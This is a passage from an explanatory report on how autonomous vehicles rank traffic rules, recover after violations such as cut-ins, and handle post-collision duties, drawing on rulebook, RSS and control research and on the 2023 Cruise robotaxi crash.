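3. If there is still none, relax the next class up instead, then both classes together, and continue upwards until a drive exists.

With N classes there are 2^N combinations, so three classes require at most eight attempts. Each optimisation usually takes less than 0.01 seconds, but each attempt requires one for every time step of the drive. This version also assumes the movements of all other road users are known in advance. A longer paper, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), adds an online version that uses only information from within range of the car's sensors.

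The same algorithm can judge a drive after the fact, failing it if the algorithm finds a better one. In one scenario with a moving vehicle, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, a drive sketched by hand broke only the minimum speed rule, with a score of 0.682. The algorithm found a drive that broke the same rule with a lower score of 0.539, so the first drive failed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this test could fail too many drives over slight differences, and they suggest a "provisional pass" that would trigger further investigation.

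This comparison is coarser than a rulebook's because it uses only the most important class of rules that each drive breaks and the largest score within that class. If those scores are equal, the two drives count as equally good, even if one also breaks several less important rules.

In another scenario, similar to the blocked lane, a vehicle has parked ahead and a pedestrian has just got out. The algorithm relaxed the minimum speed rule and stopped the car behind the parked vehicle, which was the best result under the ranking. Xiao and colleagues thought this might not be desirable, so they also relaxed lane keeping and comfort by hand, and the car went round. That drive is worse than stopping under their own ranking, so the ranking did not match what they wanted, and a car on the road would have nobody to override it. A blockage rule ranked above lane keeping, like nuTonomy's, would have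 sent the car round without manual changes.

### Turning a hierarchy into one reward

Checking combinations of rules becomes slow as the list grows. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid this by converting the whole hierarchy into a single number. They number the rules from 1, the most important, to N. Each rule has a margin ρ, which is positive if the plan satisfies the rule and negative if it does not:

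> reward = sum over all rules of ( a^(N − i + 1) × [1 if rule i holds, otherwise 0] + ρᵢ / N )

The constant a is slightly more than 2. With a = 2.01 and three rules, the bonuses for satisfying them are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. The top bonus exceeds the other two combined (6.05) by 2.07. The margins serve as a tie-breaker and are scaled so that they can change the total by at most 2.01, which is less than 2.07. A plan that satisfies the top rule therefore always gets a higher reward than one that does not.

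The planner first builds a tree of 7,776 rough plans from combinations of braking, accelerating and steering, and picks the one with the highest reward. It then improves that plan in ten small steps. For the road tests, the rules in order were to avoid collisions, not cross a solid line, not cross a dashed line, end up aligned with the lane, drive at 2 m/s or more, and drive at 15 m/s or less. In each test, a stationary car was ahead:

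| Situation | Manoeuvre | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Too late to stop, with a gap in the next lane | Changes lane | Dashed line |
| Too late to stop, with no gap | Passes on the shoulder | Solid line |
| Slow enough to stop | Stops | Minimum speed |
| Double-parked car that leaves some room | Passes within the lane | None |

Each planning cycle took at most 0.1 seconds in these tests, or 0.14 seconds at junctions. Veer and colleagues assume that the planner is given the other vehicles' future movements, which makes planning easier than on a real road. Xiao and colleagues overrode the result of stopping behind the stationary car.

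The guarantee about the top rule applies to the formula above, but the planner uses a smooth approximation because the second stage needs gradients. The approximation can reverse the order when plans only just keep or break the top rule. With the smoothing from one of the paper's illustrations, a plan that only just satisfies the top rule (margin 0.01) and clearly breaks the other two (−0.5 each) gets a reward of about 4.3, while a plan that only just breaks the top rule and clearly satisfies the others gets about 9.8. The paper's collision rule includes a buffer zone around each vehicle, so a narrow breach does not necessarily mean contact, but a designer should not rely on the strict order in such close cases.

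The bonuses depend on which rules a plan breaks, not on how badly it breaks them, and this is a more serious limitation for behaviour after a breach. If a collision is unavoidable, a plan that stays behind the solid line outranks one that crosses it, even if staying leads to a much harder impact. A rulebook that scores collisions by energy would rank the plan with the softer impact higher.

Some engineers accept a weaker form of priority in exchange for faster computation. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) groups driving rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and penalises the square of each tier's worst breach, with far larger weights for the higher tiers. A large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small breach of safety. Squaring also makes the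 penalty for small breaches very small, since a breach one tenth as large receives one hundredth of the penalty.

In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the controller replanned ten times a second, with a median solving time of 28 milliseconds. Its average compliance across sixteen safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human driving, although its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 points lower. The controller also logs how much it breaks each rule in every cycle, so an engineer can review the breaches later.

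### Adding up penalties

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) assigns penalty points to rules and adds up the points an agent incurs. The agent incurs points at every time step in which it breaks an applicable rule, so a longer breach brings a larger penalty. Three one-point offences count the same as a single three-point offence, whereas under strict priority no number of minor breaches can equal a major one.

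Their traffic example is a simplified town with 14 locations and 11 policy rules. Rolling past a stop sign costs two points. Entering a "Do not enter" road costs three, as does speeding by 20 mph or more. In normal mode, the agent minimises penalty points first and travel time second. In emergency mode, it does the reverse. On one trip across the town, the two modes led to very different plans:

| | Emergency | Normal |
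|---|---|---|
| "Do not enter" road | Drives through it | Takes another route |
| Highest speed | 85 mph | 65 mph |
| Stopped school bus | Not on its route | Waits for it |
| Penalty points | 15 | 0 |
| Travel time (units) | 30 | 67 |

Tummala and Inclezan compare this agent with an earlier one that has a "Risky" mode for emergencies. The Risky agent ignores all policies and takes the plan with the fewest steps, so it treats driving past people on a crossing as no worse than slight speeding. In one test with pedestrians crossing on the route, the Risky agent drove on, while the new agent stopped for them even in emergency mode. It stopped because of a separate hard constraint, which excludes any plan with a breach that could harm people. They mark these breaches with a very high penalty, such as 50 points. If every plan would harm someone, the constraint leaves the agent with no plan, so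 they suggest replacing it in such cases with an instruction to minimise those breaches.

The test also shows the effect of a coarse score. The new agent drove towards the pedestrians at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit before stopping for them. Driving at 65 mph would have scored the same, because the model assigns the same travel time to every speed above 55 mph and the speeding penalty stops rising at 20 mph over the limit. If the penalty had kept rising, 65 mph would have been the better choice.

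Finding a plan took about 4 to 19 seconds in the original version and up to 6 seconds in an improved one. That may be fast enough for choosing a route, but it is far too slow for steering.

### When a tiny risk decides everything

Strict priority is awkward when outcomes are uncertain, because almost every manoeuvre carries some risk of a collision, and a minute difference in that risk can settle the choice before any other rule counts. Tiny differences can be decisive even without uncertainty. In one of Xiao and colleagues' tests, a drive failed because it came slightly too close to a moving vehicle, a violation scored at 0.01. The drive that beat it crossed the lane boundary slightly more and had a violation score of 0.742 for driving too slowly.

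*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) works through an example with invented probabilities. A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Collision ranks first and is scored as the square of the impact speed. Lane keeping ranks second, and traffic flow and comfort rank last.

| Plan | Chance of a collision | Score if it happens | Expected score | Lower-priority costs |
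|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Slight delay |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | 0 | Holds up traffic, jolts passengers |
| Keep going, but move over | 0 | – | 0 | 1 metre out of lane |

Slowing gently increases the risk because some pedestrians take it as a sign that they can cross. If the planner compares expected collision scores strictly, it keeps only the last two plans, then chooses braking hard because of the lane-keeping rule. A car with this rulebook would make an emergency stop for every similar group on a pavement.

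Wongpiromsarn's solution is to give each rule its own measure of risk and a threshold:

> excess risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

All plans at or below the threshold count as equally good on that rule, so the next rule can decide between them. The measure of risk can be the expected score, the worst case, the score at a chosen percentile, or the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. The best plan depends on these choices:

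| How the planner treats collision risk | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Expected score, threshold of zero | Brake hard |
| Ignore outcomes with a total probability of up to 0.1% | Keep going |
| Worst case, threshold of zero, with 1 metre out of lane acceptable | Keep going, but move over |
| Worst case, threshold between 175 and 225 | Slow gently |

This answers the objection, but it makes the thresholds ethically important. If the threshold allowed a 0.1% chance of a collision, a fleet would hit a pedestrian about once for every thousand such groups it passed. The threshold for a single encounter therefore has to account for how many encounters the whole fleet will have.

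*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding the best plan under these rules. It goes through the rules in order of priority, each time keeping all the remaining options that meet the rule's threshold or, if none do, those with the lowest risk. Because an exact search could take too long, the algorithm can stop at any time and return its best option so far, with a guaranteed limit on how far that option is from the best possible. Wongpiromsarn tested it on a simulated motorway merge with rules on collisions, headway, comfort and how hard the car behind has to brake.

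### Who should set the priorities

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, not engineers, should set the important priorities, especially those concerning safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Manufacturers would fill in the rest. A rulebook allows this because a regulator can leave some rules unranked. The only priority they consider beyond discussion is that human safety comes first. They estimated that covering all the road rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups, compared with about 15 rules in nuTonomy's software at the time.

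One experiment gives a good reason to keep some of these choices away from manufacturers. A car travelling at 9.5 m/s cannot stop in time when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in the opposite lane and one on the wrong side of the road, in the car's own lane. If all collisions count equally, the best plan is to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path leaves more room to brake. If avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault takes priority, the best plan is to stay in lane and hit the other vehicle at a higher speed. A company that pays for the crashes it causes has a financial reason to choose the second ranking, even though it leads to a harder impact.

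Regulating only the order of the rules would not settle which plan a vehicle should choose. In the pedestrian example, four different plans came out best under the same priorities. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could issue a rulebook for judging drives afterwards, and designers would add risk measures and thresholds for planning. But the thresholds determine how much danger pedestrians face, so a regulator should probably limit them too. Tummala and Inclezan would have domain and ethics experts set the penalty points. A single fixed order may also be too rigid, and the benchmark in *ScenicRules* (2026) allows different orders in different driving contexts.

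### Duties that arise only from a breach

A rulebook compares outcomes but does not create new duties when a rule is broken. Suppose a car has hit a parked van and nobody is hurt. If no rule mentions reporting, driving off and stopping to report have the same collision score, and driving off ranks higher because it causes less delay. By contrast, the compensation operator in defeasible deontic logic can express a duty that arises when another duty is breached.

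A designer can add the missing duty as a rule of its own, because any number that depends on the outcome can serve as a score:

> reporting score = 0 if there was no collision; otherwise, the minutes until the car reports it

The designer must then decide where to rank the reporting rule. Censi and colleagues show that adding a rule below all the others preserves every existing preference, while adding it anywhere else may overturn some. But a reporting rule at the bottom would only break ties, so the car would still drive off to save time. The rule has to rank above progress, so the designer must recheck how the rulebook orders the plans it had already ranked.

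As with an unlawful line crossing, the designer has to make the car store a record of the breach. Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller plans three seconds ahead from the car's current position, heading and speed, which don't show that the car hit something a minute ago.

Tummala and Inclezan's policy rules can depend on facts that the agent's actions change, which makes this kind of duty easier to write. A designer could require the agent to report whenever it has hit something and has not yet reported it, with penalty points for every step of delay. None of their 11 traffic rules includes such a duty. In emergency mode, where saving time comes before avoiding penalties, the agent would still drive off without reporting unless the designer made reporting a hard constraint.

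## Setting how, and how fast, a vehicle must return to compliance

When a car cuts in too close in front of the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle needs to open the gap again. The developer has to decide how quickly it should do so and how hard it may brake, since another driver may be following closely behind.

### A grace period after a cut-in

*Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rizaldi and Althoff, 2015) gives an early formal version of the safe-distance rule, which requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance at every moment. Rizaldi and Althoff wanted to settle liability, on the principle that a vehicle that provably obeys every rule is not responsible for a collision. But another driver can make the ego vehicle break the safe-distance rule by cutting in. The motorway rule of Maierhofer and colleagues avoids this by giving the ego vehicle a fixed time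 to restore the distance.

They set that grace period at three seconds, listed as a user-defined parameter. They cite German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic for the duty to keep a distance, but offer no legal argument for the grace period or its length. German law, as translated in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, requires a sufficient distance only "as a rule", which leaves some room for a grace period.

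Other texts deal with cut-ins directly. Under UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems, in the version on the legal research site Lexploria, a vehicle that temporarily loses its minimum gap because of other road users must restore it at the next available opportunity, without braking harshly unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. Rule 168 in *The Official Highway Code* advises British drivers to drop back to a two-second gap if someone overtakes and pulls in ahead. National Highways' *Tailgating and how to avoid it* explains that a driver can end up tailgating unintentionally after another vehicle cuts in. None of these texts gives a deadline in seconds. The UN rule is broader than Maierhofer and colleagues' grace period because it also applies when the vehicle ahead slows down.

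In their formula, the three seconds start when the other car first enters the ego vehicle's lane, so some of the time passes before it has finished merging. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes a cut-in from Waymo's open dataset in which the lane change took 2.5 seconds. The gap to the autonomous vehicle fell from 12 metres to 5, and the other driver braked sharply. By the end, the gap was closing at 4.4 m/s, a rate that would have led to a collision in 1.1 seconds. Even if the other car had then held its speed, the autonomous vehicle would have had to brake at about 1.9 m/s² to avoid contact. A grace period for restoring the gap should never delay braking to avoid a crash.

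Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long, mainly from German motorways. About 63% of the vehicles satisfied the safe-distance rule throughout, compared with 78% for the speed limits. The results do not separate failures that followed a cut-in from ordinary tailgating, or show how long drivers took to recover, so they provide little evidence about whether three seconds is a realistic deadline.

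### How the deadline affects the car behind

Suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the gap is 25 metres short, and the car ahead holds its speed. If the ego vehicle brakes at a constant rate for T seconds, it regains ½ × braking × T² metres. The braking it needs is therefore:

> braking = 2 × 25 / T²

| Deadline | Braking | Ego vehicle's final speed | Distance lost by the car behind |
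|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 5.6 m/s² | 13.3 m/s (48 km/h) | 25 m |
| 5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 15 m |
| 10 s | 0.5 m/s² | 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 7.5 m |

The last column assumes that the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes exactly as the ego vehicle did. The gap between them therefore shrinks by 1.5 seconds times the drop in speed. A car following 20 metres behind hits the ego vehicle under the three-second deadline, but still has 12.5 metres left under the ten-second one.

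Maierhofer and colleagues have a separate rule against unnecessary braking, with a threshold of 2 m/s² for abrupt braking. The rule would not prevent this crash because it allows hard braking while the gap ahead is too short.

A fixed deadline suits only a narrow range of cut-ins. At 2 m/s², the ego vehicle can regain 9 metres in three seconds. A developer could instead choose the hardest acceptable braking and calculate the deadline from the shortfall:

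> deadline = √(2 × shortfall / acceptable braking)

With a limit of 2 m/s², this gives 3.2 seconds for a 10-metre shortfall and 5 seconds for 25 metres.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another approach is to specify how hard the vehicle must brake until the gap is safe, without setting a deadline. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, took this approach at the driving-technology company Mobileye. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind", into mathematics. The safe distance assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes hard, while the car behind first accelerates during its response time and then brakes more gently:

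> safe distance = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. After that, the rear car brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max. With both cars at 30 m/s, the formula gives:

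> 9 + 0.1 + 117 − 56.3 ≈ 70 metres

The required gap depends heavily on such assumptions:

| Rule | Gap required when both cars drive at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| Rizaldi and Althoff | Any gap above zero |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 11 m |
| Two-second rule | 60 m |
| RSS with the sample values | 70 m |

Rizaldi and Althoff assume that both cars start braking at the same instant and at the same rate. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle can brake at 10 m/s², almost as hard as the car ahead. Under either paper's rule, the gap in this example can't be 25 metres short. With the sample RSS values, a 25-metre shortfall means the gap is 45 metres instead of the required 70 metres.

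Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the situation "dangerous" when the gap falls below the safe distance, even if a crash is not imminent. At a gap of 45 metres, for example, the rear car could still avoid a crash if the car ahead made an emergency stop, but it would have to brake at 5.1 m/s² rather than 4 m/s². In a dangerous situation, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at up to the limit a during its response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the situation is no longer dangerous. If it has stopped and the gap is still unsafe, it must not move off.

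With the car ahead holding its speed, this takes less time than the earlier calculation suggests. The required gap shrinks as the ego vehicle slows, at first by about 8 metres for each metre per second. Braking at 4 m/s² makes the gap safe again in about 0.8 seconds, once the braking begins. The choice of target therefore makes a large difference to the braking needed:

| Target | Braking to meet it in 3 s | Braking to meet it in 10 s |
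|---|---|---|
| The full 25 m | 5.6 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
| A two-second gap at the new speed | 2.4 m/s² | 0.4 m/s² |
| The RSS distance at the new speed | 0.9 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |

A three-second deadline for returning to compliance is dangerous if the rule requires a fixed distance, but may be quite mild if the required distance depends on speed.

### What the RSS guarantee covers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, on a single-lane road, a car that always responds properly will not hit the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to give a machine-checked proof for movement along the lane.

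This guarantee may not apply after a cut-in. Hasuo explains that it covers only responses that begin while the gap is still safe, and a cut-in can shorten the gap from 100 metres to 10 before the ego vehicle can respond. Braking is still sensible, but the theorem no longer ensures it will be enough. RSS then assigns responsibility to the driver who cut in recklessly.

The vehicle may need to steer rather than brake. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) treats a situation as dangerous when the safety margins along and across the road are both too small. If the margin along the road failed last, the vehicle should brake. If the margin across the road failed last, the other car has moved across at very close range, and the vehicle may have to steer away instead.

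RSS also checks each nearby car separately and applies the strictest resulting limit on acceleration. This keeps the calculation fast and prevents conflicting duties. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that adding a duty to speed up when a car approaches quickly from behind could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. The drawback is that the required braking does not depend on how close the car behind is.

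### What duties follow from RSS

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas investigate this drawback by translating RSS into a deontic logic that derives duties from a ranking of possible futures. In this logic, a car ought to ensure something if all its best available actions guarantee it. They show that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident between two others. For example, a car might brake repeatedly, forcing the car behind it to do the same, until a third car hits the second.

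The argument depends on the concept of "refraining". Under the logic, a car that could refrain from facilitating the accident but deliberately does not is facilitating it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS permits this, because it makes a car responsible only for potential accidents between itself and others.

Their concern is reasonable, but the formal result is narrower than the example. Repeated braking is "deliberate" in their technical sense only if it guarantees the accident, and it usually doesn't, because the third driver could have kept a greater distance. Banning deliberate facilitation would therefore miss many cases in which a car makes an accident more likely. They also leave out the RSS rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, because they consider it too vague to formalise. A more precise version of that rule might cover some of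 these cases.

They also revised their treatment of impossible duties. Their earlier paper, *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, replaced the duty not to hit the car ahead with a duty not to hit it deliberately. In the later paper, the original duty lapses once a collision is inevitable, while the replacement stays in force and is fulfilled whatever the car does. The replacement may be easier to compute, since the car does not need a theorem prover to work out whether its duty has lapsed. But neither duty requires the car to reduce the force of the impact. To add that requirement, the designer has to rank the futures that contain a collision, with softer impacts higher.

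The earlier paper shows how such a ranking can produce a recovery duty. In its example, a car should stay behind a slower one because passing would mean driving in the opposite lane. If it pulls out anyway, the best remaining futures are those in which it gets back quickly, so the logic derives a duty to return within two time steps without needing a separate rule for the return.

However, duties do not always carry over after a failure. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas construct a case in which a car ought to do something eventually but fails to do it now. The car could still do it at the next step, but the duty has disappeared because the wrong choice led to a situation with different best actions. A designer who relies on derived duties must therefore check the ranking in the states that follow a violation, as well as in normal driving.

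The duties also depend on the weights behind the ranking. In a model of a motorway merge, the car initially had a duty to avoid a collision at the next step, and yielding was its only best action. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the weights so that not yielding was also among the best actions, that duty disappeared.

### Controllers that bring the vehicle back

Engineers can build recovery into a controller in several ways, which offer different guarantees. The simplest is to make the safe distance a soft constraint, with a penalty for any shortfall, but the planner may then never restore the full distance. If the penalty is the square of the shortfall, as in Hajieghrary and colleagues' tiered controller, the planner may leave the gap a few centimetres short in exchange for a smoother ride. A penalty proportional to the shortfall avoids this if its weight is large enough.

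A control barrier function limits how fast a safety margin can change. Let h be the actual gap minus the safe distance, so that h is −25 metres after the cut-in. The controller must satisfy:

> rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

While h is positive, it may fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. When h is negative, the right-hand side is positive, so h must rise. With γ at 0.5 per second, the shortfall is at most 5.6 metres after three seconds and 0.2 metres after ten. The condition never forces the shortfall to reach exactly zero, so a strict deadline requires a stronger condition, such as a minimum rate of recovery.

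The choice of safe distance also affects whether braking can satisfy the condition. At the start, the condition requires h to rise at 12.5 metres per second. If the safe distance is fixed, no amount of braking can achieve this at once, because the cars have the same speed and the gap is not yet changing. The engineer then needs a version of the condition that also takes relative speed into account. With the RSS distance, braking at about 1.6 m/s² is enough, since slowing down immediately reduces the gap required. In either case, the guarantee holds only while the brakes can provide the required deceleration.

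An ordinary shield has no safe action to offer once the vehicle is outside the safe set. A stabilising shield adds a strategy for getting back. One way to build it is to find every state from which the vehicle can return in one step whatever other drivers do, then every state from which it can return in two steps, and so on. At each step, the shield chooses an action that reduces the number of steps still needed. At ten decisions a second, a vehicle 20 steps away will be back within two seconds. The shield can't guarantee a return from any state this search doesn't find, and there may be many such states if the model lets other cars cut in at any moment.

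Trajectory repair changes a plan that a monitor predicts will break a rule. It keeps the early part of the plan and searches for the latest point at which the vehicle can switch to a compliant continuation. Suppose the ego vehicle plans to hold its speed but must regain the full 25 metres within ten seconds. If its braking is limited to 2 m/s², it needs to brake for five seconds, so it can follow the original plan for the first five seconds. If the deadline were three seconds, no repair would be possible at that limit.

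A successful repair satisfies the rule if other vehicles move as predicted, but it cannot undo a breach that has already happened. Starting the repair as late as possible also leaves the vehicle too close to the one ahead for longer than necessary. If the gap is already short, braking gently straight away would be safer.

### Measuring recovery

To compare these controllers, a tester can use temporal logic to measure both how quickly the vehicle recovers and how long the recovery lasts:

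> always (the gap is unsafe → within 8 seconds, the gap becomes safe and stays safe for 10 seconds)

Suppose car A restores its gap in four seconds but loses it again two seconds later, while car B takes seven seconds and then keeps the gap for a minute. Only car B satisfies the formula, even though car A recovers faster. Reporting how long each car takes to restore the gap and how long it keeps it is more useful than a pass or fail, because the engineer can then tell whether to work on the braking or on what the car does afterwards.

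Current tests can miss this difference. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 108 cut-in runs with the driving software Autoware.Universe, none of which ended in a collision. In 98 runs, the minimum time to collision fell into the most cautious of five categories. The minimum gap ratio did so in only 20 runs, and in 18 it fell into the two least cautious categories. Both measures record only the worst moment of a run, so two vehicles with the same result could take very different amounts of time to restore the gap.

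### When the duty to recover ends

Under RSS, the proper response ends when the gap is safe at the current speeds. Hasuo describes a system in which a simple safety controller takes over when the gap is about to become unsafe and returns control to the normal planner once the gap is safe again. In the example above, this happens after about 0.8 seconds of braking, with the ego vehicle at 26.9 m/s and a gap of 46 metres. If the planner immediately accelerates the vehicle back to 30 m/s, the gap will be too short again, because that speed requires 70 metres. At a steady 26.9 m/s, the vehicle needs nearly eight more seconds to open the gap that far. The designer should add a margin or require the gap to stay safe for some time before the vehicle speeds up.

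The duty can also end because the other car leaves the lane. If a second car cuts in, Maierhofer and colleagues' formula gives the ego vehicle three seconds to restore its distance from that car, without extending the time allowed for the first. A car that weaves back and forth across the lane marking can restart the ego vehicle's three seconds each time it cuts in. A developer could prevent this by counting repeated cut-ins by the same car within a short period as one.

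### When continuing is safer than going back

For some violations, trying to undo the breach is more dangerous than completing the manoeuvre. Suppose a 5-metre-long car enters a junction on red at 50 km/h and detects the violation when its front is 2 metres past the stop line. Crossing traffic uses the area from 5 to 20 metres past the line. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops about 14 metres past the line, in the path of that traffic, and reversing behind the line at 5 km/h would take another ten seconds. If it continues at 50 km/h, it clears the junction in about 1.7 seconds.

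At 20 km/h, the same car could stop about 4 metres past the line, just short of the crossing traffic. It should then stop and stay there, even though it is still over the line. Reversing could endanger a pedestrian or cyclist behind it. The recovery rule should therefore depend on where the car would come to rest:

> the car has entered on red and can stop before the crossing traffic → stop and wait
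>
> the car has entered on red and cannot stop in time, and its path is clear → leave the junction without delay

If the car cannot stop in time and its path is not clear, the planner has to compare the harm risked by braking and by steering. Braking may be best even if it leaves the car in the middle of the junction. In every case, the log should record that the car ran a red light.

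## Stopping, helping and reporting after a collision

A vehicle that has hit a pedestrian can still avoid doing more harm, help get an ambulance and keep an accurate record. Legislators wrote these duties for a driver who could get out, look under the car and use a phone. A company that runs driverless cars has to decide who or what will do each of these.

### A driver's duties when nobody is driving

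Many countries base their traffic codes on the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty agreed in Vienna. Article 31 requires a driver involved in an accident to stop as soon as they can without creating further danger, keep traffic safe at the site, and identify themselves to anyone else involved who asks. If someone is injured or killed, the driver must also notify the police and wait for them.

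The Hellenic Police's *What to do in case of a road traffic accident* gives a similar list for Greece. Drivers must stop at once without creating additional risk, keep traffic flowing safely and exchange personal and insurance details. If someone is injured or killed, they must also help the victims, stay until the authorities arrive and prevent interference with evidence. The Croatian Ministry of the Interior's *Traffic accident procedure* requires drivers to preserve the scene only as far as they can without endangering traffic.

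Without a driver, most of these duties need both the vehicle and people elsewhere:

| Duty | What the vehicle can do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brake and stay still | A remote operator decides whether it may move again |
| Make the scene safe | Switch on its hazard lights | The operator asks the police to close the lane |
| Help the injured | Stay still and open a voice link | The operator calls an ambulance, and people at the scene give first aid |
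| Give details | Display a phone number and the insurer's name | The company answers questions |
| Notify the police | Send an automatic alert | The operator explains what happened |
| Preserve evidence | Save its sensor data | The company keeps the data and hands it over |

Lawmakers assign duties after a crash in different ways. A Texas statute of 2017 applies the state's ordinary crash duties to the automated vehicle or to any human operator, so a machine can have a duty to give aid. Florida's law of 2019 exempts a fully autonomous vehicle from the section on giving information and aid if its owner promptly contacts the police or if the vehicle can alert them itself, so a call to the police can replace giving aid. German law is more specific. It requires the technical supervisor to contact the passengers and take any measures needed for traffic safety when the vehicle enters a minimal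 risk condition, but it does not mention injured pedestrians.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco next to a human-driven Nissan. Contractors in Arizona could give the robotaxi guidance, but only when its software sent a request. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman stepped into it against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

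Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used their reports to reconstruct the sequence. Times are in seconds from the robotaxi's impact:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is doing 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It is now doing about 13.5 mph |
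| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
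| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a fault mode, and the car begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, with a rear wheel on her legs |

The pull-over dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

The robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. It sped up while she was crossing in front of it, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. It would also have stopped in time if it had braked the moment she entered its lane. Carrier Management (2024) reports Exponent's view that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. But Koopman notes that almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi had predicted colliding paths for the two, but its software did not account for the possibility that other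 road users might hit each other.

A crash in Dallas in August 2026 resembled the scenario that Cruise employees called an "insane hypothetical". CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died after a car hit him and threw him into a robotaxi from another company, Waymo, in the opposite lane.

### A sensible rule with a false trigger

Cruise's engineers had written a rule for what to do after a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a subsystem that detected collisions and chose between pulling over out of traffic and staying put. Its choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this crash, the relevant part amounted to:

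> side impact → pull over out of traffic
>
> frontal impact that runs over a person → stay still

Both lines are reasonable. A car that stays in the lane after a scrape along its side may cause a second crash. But the software had wrongly classed this collision as a side impact, so it followed the first line. The rule worked as its designers intended, and Exponent found no hardware or software failure.

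The classification depended on tracking data from just before the impact, when the woman was too close to the car for its lidar (laser sensors) to detect most of her. A map error also contributed to the decision to move. Before the impact, the software had detected an object it could not identify, treated it as a possible pedestrian, and braked. After the impact, it stopped treating the object as a possible pedestrian. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

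The car stopped dragging her because its software made another misdiagnosis. Her body was blocking the car, which made one wheel spin, and the software treated the spinning as a fault in the car's movement. Without this error, the car could have continued pulling over for up to 100 feet.

In the earlier solid-line example, the duty to return did not take effect because there was no record of the breach. Here the software recorded a collision, but of the wrong kind, so it selected the wrong duty.

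Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that the car would have stayed still with the updated version. The company estimated that the old software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have between one such collision every two years and nearly five a year.

### Who called for help, and what Cruise disclosed

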